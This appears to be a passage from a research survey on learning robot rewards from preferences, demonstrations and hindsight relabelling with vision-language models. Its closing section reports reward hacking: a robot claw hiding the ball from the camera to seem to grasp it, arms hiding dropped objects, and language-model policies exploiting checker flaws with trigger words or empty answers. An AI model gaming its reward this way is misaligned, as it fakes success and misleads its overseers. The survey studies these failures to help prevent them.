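| C: nudges the container, then drops the tape beside the bowl | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Under the container instruction, the model predicts that people will prefer B to A 95 per cent of the time, with or without the offset, so more comparisons of this kind would not expose the problem. But if the learner labels each episode with the goal that has the highest learned score, it labels all three as examples of putting the container in the bowl. The tape instruction is left with no examples, even though episode A carried it out perfectly.

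Li and colleagues warned that if one task's hand-written reward is always higher than the others', every episode will be assigned to that task. A programmer can check for such a task, but training a reward model on comparisons may produce one by accident.

The maximum-entropy rule behind HIPI avoids the problem, because subtracting log Z(g), the logarithm of the partition function, removes the offset if every episode has H steps:

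R(τ, g) + H c(g) − log E[ exp( R(τ′, g) + H c(g) ) ] = R(τ, g) − log E[ exp R(τ′, g) ]

Here the expectation is over trajectories before rewards are considered. The offset may not cancel if the trajectories differ in length. Even in episodes of fixed length, it may not cancel if the learner relabels single steps by their expected future reward, because a step near the end has fewer offsets remaining.

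A change of scale doesn't cancel. Suppose raters are three times as consistent about the tape as about the container, so the learned tape rewards are 9, 0 and 6. The next table gives each episode's most likely label under the maximum-entropy rule, assuming equal prior probabilities for the three episodes and for the two goals.

| Episode | Correct rewards | Offset on container | Tape rewards tripled |
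|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tape, 94% | Tape, 94% | Tape, 96% |
| B | Container, 96% | Container, 96% | Container, over 99% |
| C | Tape, 69% | Tape, 69% | Container, 71% |

Episode C's label changes even though the order of the raters' preferences stays the same. The episode was 1 point behind the best tape episode and is now 3 points behind, while it is still 2 points behind the best container episode. Clear-cut episodes keep their labels, but the labels of partial successes, which are common early in training, may change.

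Offset and scale don't affect AIR's percentile rule when episodes have equal length, but the rule discards the information needed to choose a goal for episode C. The goals tie because, for each one, episode C's reward is at least as high as that of two of the three episodes. Li and colleagues break such ties by comparing the episode's reward with the policy's expected return, which again depends on scale.

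An operator could get the missing information by showing a person one clip and asking which of two instructions it fits better. The answer depends on R(τ, g) − R(τ, g′), which includes the difference between the two goals' offsets. The operator could also mark a few clips as successes for each goal and use their scores as reference points. Both options require judgements that ordinary preference learning doesn't collect.

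### Using comparisons only to guide exploration

Wrong answers are a more immediate problem than ambiguous ones. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and the method of Christiano and colleagues usually did well with correct labels, but often did badly when the simulated teacher gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time or chose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. On the four-legged robot, letting the teacher skip a pair or call it a tie worked better than forcing a correct choice every time.

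Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, respond by keeping human judgements out of the policy's objective. They argue that a reward has two jobs, defining the best behaviour and helping the agent to find it, and they use people only for the second. In their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), every goal is a state. A person sees two states that the agent has reached and says which is closer to the goal. A network learns a closeness score q(s, g) from these answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. HuGE then repeats these steps:

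1. Choose a goal g.
2. Choose a "breadcrumb", a state the agent has already reached, with probability proportional to exp(α q(s, g)).
3. Command the policy to go to the breadcrumb, then take random actions from there.
4. Relabel the episode with the states it reached, and train the policy to copy its actions, as in goal-conditioned supervised learning.
5. Collect more comparisons from time to time and update the closeness score.

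The closeness score affects only which states the agent explores from. A constant added to all of a goal's scores cancels in step 2, since the agent chooses among states for one goal at a time. The scale also matters less, because if inconsistent answers shrink the scores, the agent just explores more widely, as it would with a smaller α.

HuGE can also learn to reach the real goal when the learned score has false peaks. An agent that maximises such a score as its reward can settle on the wrong peak, whereas HuGE explores from all of them. When Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to the labels, HuGE took longer but still succeeded.

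HuGE was tested on six simulated tasks, including mazes, stacking blocks and working in a kitchen, using program-generated comparisons. Over four runs per task, it had a higher success rate during training than an agent that used comparisons to learn a reward in the usual way. By the end of training, it matched a version that always explored from the best available state. It also needed about half as many labels as DDL, an earlier method in which a person picks the state to explore from. HuGE's closeness score can apply a person's choices to new states, which DDL can't do.

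For the kitchen task, 109 non-experts in 13 countries supplied 2,678 labels. The recommended number was 30 per person, which took less than two minutes on average. The agent learned better from these labels than from the program's labels. It also learned better than it did from 1,670 labels supplied by four people, though the larger group provided more labels as well as more variety.

Two experiments used a physical LoCoBot robot with camera images, starting from a policy trained on five demonstrations. Learning to pick up and place an object took about 130 labels over 20 hours, and learning to draw took 150 labels over 6 hours.

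The separation increases the robot time needed. Exploration slows when labels are noisier or requested less often. In a four-room maze, Torne and colleagues varied the gap between rounds of questions from 1 to 500 episodes. Longer gaps reduced the number of labels needed but increased the number of steps. That trade-off is worthwhile in simulation, but on a real robot the extra steps may take more effort than the extra labels would.

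In HuGE, human preferences also no longer determine what counts as good behaviour. If raters consistently prefer clips in which the arm avoids the tape, HuGE may explore from different states, but its policy still learns only to reach the goal state. The policy also has the weaknesses of copying relabelled episodes, including the bias towards lucky actions. HuGE therefore suits tasks where the operator can specify the goal as a state and reaching it is hard, but it can't use preferences to learn what an instruction means.

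### Asking what makes one clip better

Some answers are unreliable because the question is vague. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one clip it uses its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may disagree about which clip is better overall but agree about which is cleaner.

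Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) lets annotators name the qualities they are judging, such as speed, care or hygiene, and choose the better clip for each quality. The reward model has the same form as the goal-conditioned model above, with a description of the quality in place of the goal. It scores whole episodes, and each step's contribution can depend on everything before it, so the model can penalise the robot for having used its fingers, which a model given only the final image could not do.

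FPL then trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions given each episode's scores for all the qualities. To get good behaviour, the operator asks for high scores. The method standardises the scores for each quality across the dataset, which removes their arbitrary offset and scale and makes them convenient to request. However, a high score still only means that the behaviour is better than most of the data, which doesn't guarantee that it is successful, and the same behaviour would score lower if the dataset improved.

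On four tasks with a physical robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, FPL's average result was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. Each method had 20 trials on each task. The simulated tasks help show where the gain comes from. In two of them, the robot had to put a nut on a peg quickly, and the measure was throughput. Higher numbers are better in every column.

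| Method | Rearranging objects, success | Right peg, throughput | Left peg, throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| FPL's rewards, averaged | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Overall preferences | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| FPL | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The method in the overall-preferences row used as many comparisons as FPL. On rearranging objects, FPL's lead over it is within the margin of error for three runs. FPL's advantage is clearer on the peg tasks. The data contained fast and slow demonstrations for the left peg but only slow ones for the right, and FPL learned to be fast on the right as well. It also switched pegs on request without retraining.

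Averaging FPL's rewards into one number did much worse, even with the same reward model. That experiment also changed how the policy learned from the rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Still, averaging treats one unit of speed as equal in value to one unit of care, which human preference comparisons cannot establish.

Asking more questions about each pair was also efficient. For the toast task, annotators made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs, using 41 labels. Each judgement took about half as long as an overall preference because the annotator had already watched the clips. The main inconvenience is that someone must later choose which scores to request, and the policy accepts scores only for the qualities it was trained on.

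In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) ask people for both an overall preference and the reasons behind it. Their simulated off-road robot drives to a goal around obstacles. In each of 350 queries, a person compared two drives with the same start, goal and obstacles, then ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the preference and the reasons, and the agent received the model's output in addition to a hand-written task reward.

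Comparisons leave the reward for each step undetermined, so Nayak and colleagues add a penalty for large rewards and for abrupt changes between steps. Among rewards that differ only by a constant, the penalty on size favours the one whose average is zero. This makes training more stable but adds no information about how one goal compares with another.

The table gives success rates for two weights on the learned reward. The last two columns show how often three annotators preferred the resulting drives, without knowing which policy produced each one.

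| Training objective | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped when there was no penalty. But the penalty alone did about as well as the two together, and at the larger weight it had the highest success rate. It also requires no extra work from the annotators. Collecting reasons is therefore easier to justify if the operator wants to understand the reward than if the only aim is a better policy.

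### Combining preferences with demonstrations

Preferences provide little information at the start of training, when every clip shows aimless movement, but demonstrations can provide more. The usual approach is to learn from the demonstrations first and then adjust the reward with preferences, which may lose some of what was learned from the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes LEOPARD, a method that trains on both throughout.

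LEOPARD turns all feedback into rankings. A preference ranks one clip above another, and a demonstration ranks above everything the agent does. Deliberately bad demonstrations rank below the agent's behaviour. For each trajectory τ that ranks above others, the model maximises

exp( β R(τ) ) / ( exp( β R(τ) ) + Σ_{τ′ below τ} exp( β R(τ′) ) )

When only one trajectory is below τ, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The constant β can differ between sources of feedback, so the method can account for one person being more reliable than another if the difference in reliability is known.

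Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with 16 runs each. With an equal mix of preferences and demonstrations, it beat the usual two-stage approach on all four. On half-cheetah, for example, its final true reward was 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best version of the two-stage approach. The next table compares the mixture with a single type of feedback. The mixture contained half as much of each type, and higher numbers are better.

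| Feedback | Half-cheetah | Cliff walking | Lunar lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

Most of the gaps between "both" and "demonstrations" are small compared with the variation between runs, so the mixture is a safe choice but not clearly the best. Its advantage over preferences alone is clearest in cliff walking, where preferences alone failed. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, and the demonstrations came from agents trained on that reward. Human demonstrations would probably be less consistent.

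None of these tasks had goals. With goals, each ranking would have to apply to a single goal, because a perfect demonstration of putting the tape in the bowl is a poor attempt at the container instruction. LEOPARD also assumes that demonstrations are better than anything the agent will do later. If the agent learned to match the demonstrator, LEOPARD would still rank its attempts below the demonstrations, much as AGILE's classifier counts the agent's successes as failures.

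Adding demonstrations does not determine the offsets either. Demonstrations of each goal, like comparisons, leave a separate constant undetermined for that goal, and LEOPARD's rankings compare trajectories of equal length. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity when each rules out rewards the other allows, but they note that most sources leave similar gaps within a single environment. A learner that has to choose between goals needs some feedback that compares them.

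## How can failed attempts be relabelled when goals are instructions?

To reuse the attempt that put the tape in the bowl, a learner needs a describer in place of the achieved-goal map and a judge in place of the predicate. The describer returns an instruction that the attempt satisfied, and the judge returns whether a given attempt satisfies a given instruction. A success classifier such as LOReL's can act as the judge, but it can only score an attempt against an instruction it is given.

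### Writing both functions by hand

*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) defines the two functions separately and uses hand-written programs for both. A simulated agent pushes coloured objects to make statements about their arrangement true, for example that a cyan ball is behind the green one. The simulator records which objects are in front of, behind, left of or right of each other, and each statement has a small program that checks this record.

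Before each push, the simulator lists statements that are false, then checks them again afterwards. Any statement that has become true is an instruction that the push fulfilled, so the learner stores a copy of the push with that instruction and a reward of 1. It also stores copies with instructions that the agent fulfilled later in the episode, and discounts their reward by the number of steps in between. A push that moves nothing gets no label, which avoids the useless copies that ordinary relabelling makes when a gripper never touches the box.

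The agent trained on 70 per cent of a set of 600 instructions. It then completed about 21 instructions per 100-step episode, both on those instructions and on the 30 per cent held out. An agent acting at random completed about 0.2. In a harder test, no training instruction had the word "red" in its first half. The agent completed about 20 training instructions per episode, but only 8 when the instructions had "red" in the first half. Without relabelling, the agent learned far less.

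These programs need the exact position of every object, which a physical robot doesn't have. Even in simulation, they took up most of the computing time. Jiang and colleagues suggested that an image-captioning model could replace the describer and a question-answering model could replace the judge.

### Learning the describer from the agent's successes

When an agent succeeds, the commanded instruction is a correct description of what it did. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, used this to train a describer without any human labels. Their agent moves around a grid with ten objects and follows instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The method works as follows:

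1. Run an episode with a commanded instruction.
2. If the agent succeeds, store the final state with the instruction, and train the describer to predict such instructions from final states.
3. If the agent fails and the describer is accurate enough, generate an instruction from the final state and store a copy of the episode with it.
4. Train the agent off-policy on all the stored episodes.

This creates a cold-start problem, since the describer learns from successes but is needed because successes are rare. Cideron and colleagues began relabelling after 1,000 successes, when the describer got about 18 per cent of instructions completely right. In a separate test, a describer trained on 5,000 successes got about 70 per cent completely right. Collecting the first thousand was feasible because, with ten objects in the room, even a poor agent sometimes picks up the right one. A robot that practises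 only "put the green container in the bowl" and never succeeds would collect no examples.

Once relabelling began, the agent and the describer improved together, since each new success also gave the describer a new example. Plain Q-learning still succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time after 5 million steps. With a perfect hand-written describer, the agent quickly reached 40 per cent, and HIGhER nearly matched it. By then its describer was 78 per cent accurate.

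A describer that is right only 18 per cent of the time may still help. To test how much accuracy matters, Cideron and colleagues randomly changed the four attributes (size, shade, colour and type) in a perfect describer's instructions. When each attribute had a 50 per cent chance of being changed, only about 6 per cent of the instructions were still completely correct, but the agent did 80 per cent as well as with perfect labels. This may be partly because most instructions contained more detail than the agent needed, since 1.7 attributes were enough on average to identify an object in the room.

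HIGhER's judge may also have helped. In the paper's pseudocode, the environment's own reward function scores each relabelled episode, so a wrong instruction would earn no reward and do little harm. The abstract, however, describes relabelled episodes as simply receiving a positive reward. If the pseudocode is right, HIGhER replaces only the describer and still assumes a known reward.

*Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) tried the same idea on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of two objects. In the hardest version, with 81 possible instructions, the success rate was about 65 per cent with a learned describer and 40 per cent without relabelling. Surprisingly, it was only 30 per cent with a hand-written describer that was always correct.

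Röder and colleagues suggest that the learned describer's mistakes added useful variety. They also mention hindsight bias. If the robot understood "green" but moved badly and hit the blue object, its movements count as a sensible response to "blue" in the relabelled copy. That could explain why relabelling hurt performance, but the same bias should affect relabelling with the learned describer. This is weak evidence that errors help a learner, because each method had five runs and neither explanation was tested.

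The learner can relabel some failed attempts by deleting the parts of the instruction that they didn't satisfy. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) does this for language models that must satisfy several constraints in one response, rewriting the request to keep only the constraints that the response met. Similarly, if a robot is told to "put the container in the bowl without touching the tape" and does so but touches the tape, the attempt can be relabelled "put the container in the bowl". But if the robot puts the tape in the bowl instead, deletion can't produce the label "put the tape in the bowl".

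### Using a pretrained model as the describer

A pretrained vision-language model avoids the cold start because it learned to describe images before the agent made its first attempt. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) used one called Flamingo. Their simulated agent could already lift things but didn't know the names of ten objects, such as a plane and a racket. They had it lift objects about 10,000 times, showed Flamingo the last image of each episode and asked what the object was. They then trained the agent to copy its own actions, with "Lift a" followed by Flamingo's answer as the instruction.

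The agent's success rate rose from 7 to 64 per cent, compared with 98 per cent when the labels came from the simulator. Changing the question also changed what the agent learned. In an experiment with five objects in five colours, Sumers and colleagues labelled the same episodes once by name and once by colour. The resulting agents succeeded 83 per cent of the time on names and 81 per cent on colours. An operator can therefore choose which of several true descriptions to use.

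This method has no judge, so the agent learns to repeat its actions when given whatever instruction the describer returned for them. Sumers and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by comparing two prompts, one of which included 32 labelled example images. They also tried discarding the half of the labels with the lowest Flamingo confidence scores.

| Prompt | Labels with the correct name | Agent's success, all labels | Agent's success, confident half |
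|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Question and 32 examples | 77.2% | 52.9% | 78.6% |

The examples made the labels more accurate but the agent worse. Without examples, Flamingo's wrong labels were often phrases such as "a raycasting object", which had little effect because nobody later asked the agent to lift one. With examples, Flamingo nearly always named one of the ten objects, even when its confidence was low. Labelling a plane as a car teaches the agent to lift planes when someone asks for a car.

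The important quantity is therefore precision, meaning the fraction of episodes labelled "lift a car" that show the agent lifting a car. Across the ten objects and four sets of labels, precision affected success nearly ten times as much as the overall share of correct labels did. Discarding uncertain labels leaves less data but improves precision, so it is usually worthwhile when the robot can collect more.

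### Using a language model as the judge

If the operator can list the useful instructions in advance, the learner doesn't need a describer. It can check every state against every instruction, as Matthews and colleagues did with their 512 goals. Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) used a language model for these checks in *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*. They had recordings from a grid world, written out as text, and a list of 500 training goals such as "pick up a ball", but no rewards.

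Checking around 200,000 states for each goal would have required about 100 million judgements from the language model. Instead, the model labelled up to 5,000 varied states per goal, and a small network for each goal learned to reproduce those labels. These networks then supplied the rewards for Q-learning.

Pouplin and colleagues set the networks' thresholds so that at least 95 per cent of accepted states were real successes. This made false positives rare but false negatives common for some goals. The network for "go to a box" detected 38 per cent of the real successes, and the network for "go to red door" detected only 0.2 per cent. The red-door network was still 94 per cent accurate, because most states are failures and it rejected almost everything. Pouplin and colleagues attribute most errors to the small networks, not to the language model.

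They argue that false positives matter more than false negatives, because a false positive adds a wrong training example, whereas a false negative only removes a correct one. They could tolerate losing examples because a longer list of goals easily produces more. But the extra examples don't help an operator who specifically wants the robot to go to the red door.

The policies from Q-learning succeeded 16 per cent of the time. Pouplin and colleagues used them to generate action sequences for training a second language model, which then succeeded 65 per cent of the time on the training goals and 45 per cent on new goals in new grids. Before this training, the same model succeeded 17 per cent of the time. The judge's task was easier than it would be on a real robot, because it read the positions of objects as text instead of having to find them in a video.

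### Learning from Hindsight

Xu and colleagues use a vision-language model to describe and judge attempts while the robot is still learning. Their method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. LfH adds relabelling to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same instruction.

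For a group of K attempts with rewards R_1, …, R_K, GRPO gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + δ)

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the robot nothing. LfH creates a second group from the same attempts:

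1. Check whether the group's mean reward is below 0.8. If not, leave the group alone.
2. Pick one of the failed attempts at random.
3. Give the vision-language model the video, the original instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. It returns either a short instruction that describes what the robot did, or "Nothing".
4. If it returns an instruction g′, ask the model in a separate query whether each attempt in the group completed g′. "Yes" scores 1, "no" scores 0 and "unsure" scores 0.5.
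5. Compute new advantages from these scores and train on both groups.

In the simulated experiments, a group has eight attempts, so the threshold of 0.8 allows relabelling when up to six succeed. This threshold worked better than 0.5 or 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 restricts relabelling to groups with no successes and so leaves the failures in mixed groups unused. Relabelling every group also did worse than using the 0.8 threshold. When the robot nearly always succeeds at the commanded instruction, the extra labels mostly add noise.

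The object list keeps the model from using made-up names or different names for the same object across videos. The "Nothing" option is for attempts in which the robot only hovered or stayed still. Without it, the model would have to describe accidental movement as if it were a task. The prompt also requires the model to check for signs of contact, such as the object tilting or its shadow changing, before reporting that the robot touched an object.

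Suppose a group has four attempts at putting the green container in the bowl, and the describer returns "put the tape in the bowl" for one of them.

| Attempt | Reward, container in bowl | Score, tape in bowl | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the tape in the bowl | 0 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Drops the tape where the arm hides it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Moves the container towards the bowl | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
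| Hovers above the table | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

The original rewards are all zero, so GRPO alone would discard this group. Under the new instruction, the group has a success, two failures and an unclear case. The negative advantages apply only to the tape instruction, so the third attempt doesn't teach the robot to avoid moving the container when asked to move it.

All four attempts need to share one instruction because an advantage compares rewards within a group, and Xu and colleagues point out that scores for different instructions would not be comparable. If the describer labelled every attempt correctly with its own instruction, each attempt would also score 1, and all the advantages would be zero again. With a shared instruction, the third attempt counts only as a failure, although it would be a success for "move the green container towards the bowl".

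### Correcting for the change of instruction

The robot chose its actions under the commanded instruction g, but LfH uses them to train the robot's behaviour under g′. Rauber and colleagues' exact correction divides each action's probability under g′ by its probability under g, then multiplies these ratios over every step so far.

Over a long episode, this product usually shrinks towards zero. If every ratio were 0.94, the product would be about 0.002 after 100 steps and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ after 400. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², and 17 per cent of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The largest tenth of the products made up 69 per cent of the total weight, so a few steps would have dominated training.

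LfH therefore keeps only the ratio for the current step:

π_θ(a_t | o_t, g′) / π_old(a_t | o_t, g)

where o_t is the robot's observation at step t, π_old is the policy that collected the attempt and π_θ is the one in training. The median of this ratio was 0.94, so most steps keep a reasonable weight. The simplification introduces a bias, because it ignores how the robot got to its current position. If the gripper is already above the tape, the ratio accounts for how likely the robot is to close it under "put the tape in the bowl". It doesn't account for whether the robot would have moved to the tape under that instruction.

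The bias is small when the two instructions lead to similar actions. Accepting it worked clearly better than the exact correction, which did worse than GRPO without relabelling. A version of the exact correction with rescaled weights also did worse. LfH also limits the damage from bad labels by capping the total contribution of the relabelled groups to each update.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

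Relabelling helped a robot learn the simulated task "close the microwave", at which it never succeeded at first and never improved with GRPO alone. With LfH, it learned from attempts relabelled as "Put the mug inside the microwave" and even "Pull the microwave door open". Its success rate reached 60 per cent after 60 training steps and eventually 94 per cent. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups but left the scores unchanged, the final success rate was 0 per cent, so the robot was evidently learning what the words meant and not just benefiting from extra updates.

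The main experiments used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that keeps familiar scenes but changes what the robot has to do in them. Across four sets of ten tasks, with four runs each, LfH took 6 training steps to match the level that GRPO reached after about 30, so it needed about a fifth of the attempts. Xu and colleagues measure improvement relative to each task's starting success rate, which can make small absolute gains look large. On one of the four sets, LfH had a success rate of 29 per cent after 20 steps, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO.

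Xu and colleagues tested whether a more detailed reward would solve the same problem by giving GRPO progress scores from the reward model ROBOMETER, but LfH did better. The scores still measured progress on the commanded instruction, and putting the tape in the bowl makes no progress towards getting the container there. With or without progress scores, GRPO could use only 20 to 40 per cent of its groups after those with nearly uniform rewards were discarded, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for LfH.

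Other experiments changed one part of LfH at a time:

- Replacing the new instruction with a paraphrase of the original one, and keeping the original rewards, helped only slightly.
- Keeping the original instruction and letting the vision-language model score the attempts also helped only slightly.
- Random rewards, which make a group usable without making it informative, had little benefit.
- Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option made learning slower.
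- A vision-language model with 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion kept most of the benefit.

The first two results matter most because they show that neither varied wording nor a second scoring of the commanded task explains the gain. The robot benefits when the instruction and the scores change together. Extra training on the same attempts didn't close the gap either. However, LfH uses a lot of computation. In simulation, labelling and judging took about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 processors.

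On the physical Franka arm, LfH raised the success rate for the green container from zero to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22 per cent. When the robot grasped the tape, as it often did, GRPO could only treat the attempt as a failure, whereas LfH used it to teach the robot which object the word "tape" refers to. The difference in success rates is large, but each method had only one training run, so some of it may be due to chance.

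### Which mistakes can the judge catch?

The judge can catch mistakes that the describer makes by overlooking details or by relying on the original instruction. The describer's prompt contains that instruction, which might lead the model to report what the robot was supposed to do. The judge's prompt omits the original instruction and requires the model to compare the first and last frames and check each part of the new one. If the describer returns "put the tape in the bowl" but the tape landed beside the bowl, the judge has a good chance of catching the error. Unless another attempt did put the tape in the bowl, the judge would then give every attempt a 0, and the false label would have no effect.

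However, the describer and the judge are the same model, given the same video from the same fixed camera. If the arm hides the tape, neither can determine where it landed. If the model confuses two objects in one query, it will probably do so in the other. The proposed instruction may also bias the judge towards confirming it. Xu and colleagues include an example in which the describer wrongly reported that the robot poured a wine bottle's contents into a bowl. A judge that made the same mistake would produce a false positive. The "unsure" option helps only if the model can detect its own uncertainty.

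The judge also can't correct a label that is true but unhelpful. "Move the tape" correctly describes putting the tape in the bowl, but it teaches the robot less than a more specific label would. The judge never receives attempts that the describer labelled "Nothing".

Relabelling can also fail when the new instruction paraphrases the original. LfH uses the original reward if the two instructions match, but the comparison ignores only capitalization and punctuation, so it misses paraphrases. If the describer labels a failed attempt with a paraphrase such as "place the green container into the bowl", the judge could give it a 1 even though a person has already given it a 0.

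Finally, under the judge's prompt, an instruction is complete only if the last frame shows the goal. This suits instructions about where objects should end up, but not instructions about the path, such as "go around the tape". For robots that follow directions through buildings, *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) generates instructions that describe the whole path and then verifies them separately.

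More independent evidence would catch more of the shared errors. A second camera could show what the arm hides, and a different model might not confuse the same objects. Xu and colleagues suggest occasional checks by a person. On the physical robot, a person already watches every attempt, but judging all 160 against a second instruction would double that person's work. Checking only the attempt that the describer labelled in each group of four would add at most 40 judgements.

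## What happens when a policy is trained against an imperfect learned reward?

Even a fairly accurate judge can give most of its rewards to failures if successes are rare. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts to put the green container in the bowl and succeeds 20 times. A judge that recognises 90 per cent of successes will reward 18 of them. If it also rewards 5 per cent of the 980 failures, that adds another 49 attempts. Only 18 of the 67 rewarded attempts, about 27 per cent, are real successes. If the judge rewards 1 per cent of failures instead, about 65 per cent of the rewarded attempts are real successes.

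In general, the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded, which is the judge's precision, equals

p (1 − FNR) / [ p (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) FPR ]

where p is the robot's success rate, FNR is the share of successes that the judge rejects and FPR is the share of failures that it passes. The table keeps FNR at 10 per cent.

| Success rate | Precision, 5% of failures passed | Precision, 1% of failures passed |
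|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 31% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

A test set often contains about as many successes as failures, so a judge that is 95 per cent precise in testing can be only 27 per cent precise at the start of training, when successes are rarer. The same judge can also be reliable for easy goals and unreliable for hard ones. Relabelling avoids part of this problem when a describer proposes the new goal, as in Learning from Hindsight, because the judge is then applied to instructions that the attempt has probably satisfied.

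### Why training changes the error rate

Precision rises in the table as the robot improves, assuming that the judge keeps passing the same share of failures. That share may change because training changes which failures the robot produces, so the problem may not go away as the robot improves.

Suppose the robot repeatedly makes attempts, then learns to reproduce the ones the judge rewarded, in the same proportions. Suppose also that two judges each pass 5 per cent of failures at the start. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second always passes one kind of failure, in which the robot drops the container behind the bowl where the camera can't see it, and rejects every other kind. The table gives the robot's true success rate with each judge.

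| Rounds of training | Random mistakes | One repeatable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 87% | 25% |
| 3 | 99% | 23% |

After one round, both robots have copied 49 failures for every 18 successes. The first robot's failures are ordinary, so its judge rejects 95 per cent of them the next time. The second robot's failures are now all of the hidden kind, and its judge passes every one, so the false positive rate has risen from 5 to 100 per cent although the judge hasn't changed. The two judges would get the same score if tested on the robots' original attempts.

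Real training moves more gradually than this, but it has already produced such failures. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an example from Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017), in which a robot claw was supposed to grasp a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the reward model rewarded it. A person who saw only that camera's picture could have made the same mistake. The lifting arm that Xu and Denil trained exploited a similar limit in what the camera showed when it dropped its object and kept its gripper out of view.

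### Which errors does a policy exploit?

The most detailed evidence comes from language models. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic rewards used to train language models, mostly for mathematics and programming. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often the reward is wrong than on whether the policy can find an error and trigger it again.

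Random errors are the milder case. If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average learned reward is

FPR + J × (true reward), where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The judge in the first example has a J of 0.85. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant FPR and leaves a signal J times as strong. Learning should therefore slow down as J falls, stop when J is zero, and go in the wrong direction when J is negative. In one experiment, reversing the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from about 76 to 72 per cent.

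This analysis has limits. Another model collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. In experiments on code with J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The analysis also uses averages, so it misses a practical difficulty for a robot that rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 2 per cent, a group of eight attempts contains on average 0.14 rewarded successes and 0.39 rewarded failures, so most groups carry little information about the task.

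Repeatable errors can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, added false positives to a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under normal training. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. But when the trick worked only half the time, the policy didn't adopt it.

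The damage grew with the product of how often the policy used the trick before training and how much more reward the trick earned it. A policy that can solve most problems without tricks gains little from one that works half the time. By the same reasoning, a robot that succeeds 2 per cent of the time would gain much more from it. Hard goals are therefore riskier, both because a larger share of their rewards is wrong at the start and because the policy has more to gain from exploiting the errors.

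Unplanned errors follow the same pattern. In one set of experiments with a language model as the judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers, which it settled on within about 170 steps. Weak tests in a set of programming tasks also rewarded many incorrect programs, but the policy's accuracy on other tasks barely changed and the false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. Those errors were specific to particular tasks, so the policy couldn't exploit them elsewhere.

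Policies also take longer to find some reward errors than others. When experimenters planted eight biases in a judge, policies found six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run can therefore miss an error that would ruin a longer run.

A robot has to find exploits by moving, not by typing a particular word, so these numbers won't carry over directly. But a fixed camera has the same blind spots in every attempt, so exploits that rely on them are easy to repeat. *CriticHack* found wrong-object failures after training against two robot reward models, which also suggests that robots can learn to exploit repeatable errors in a reward model.

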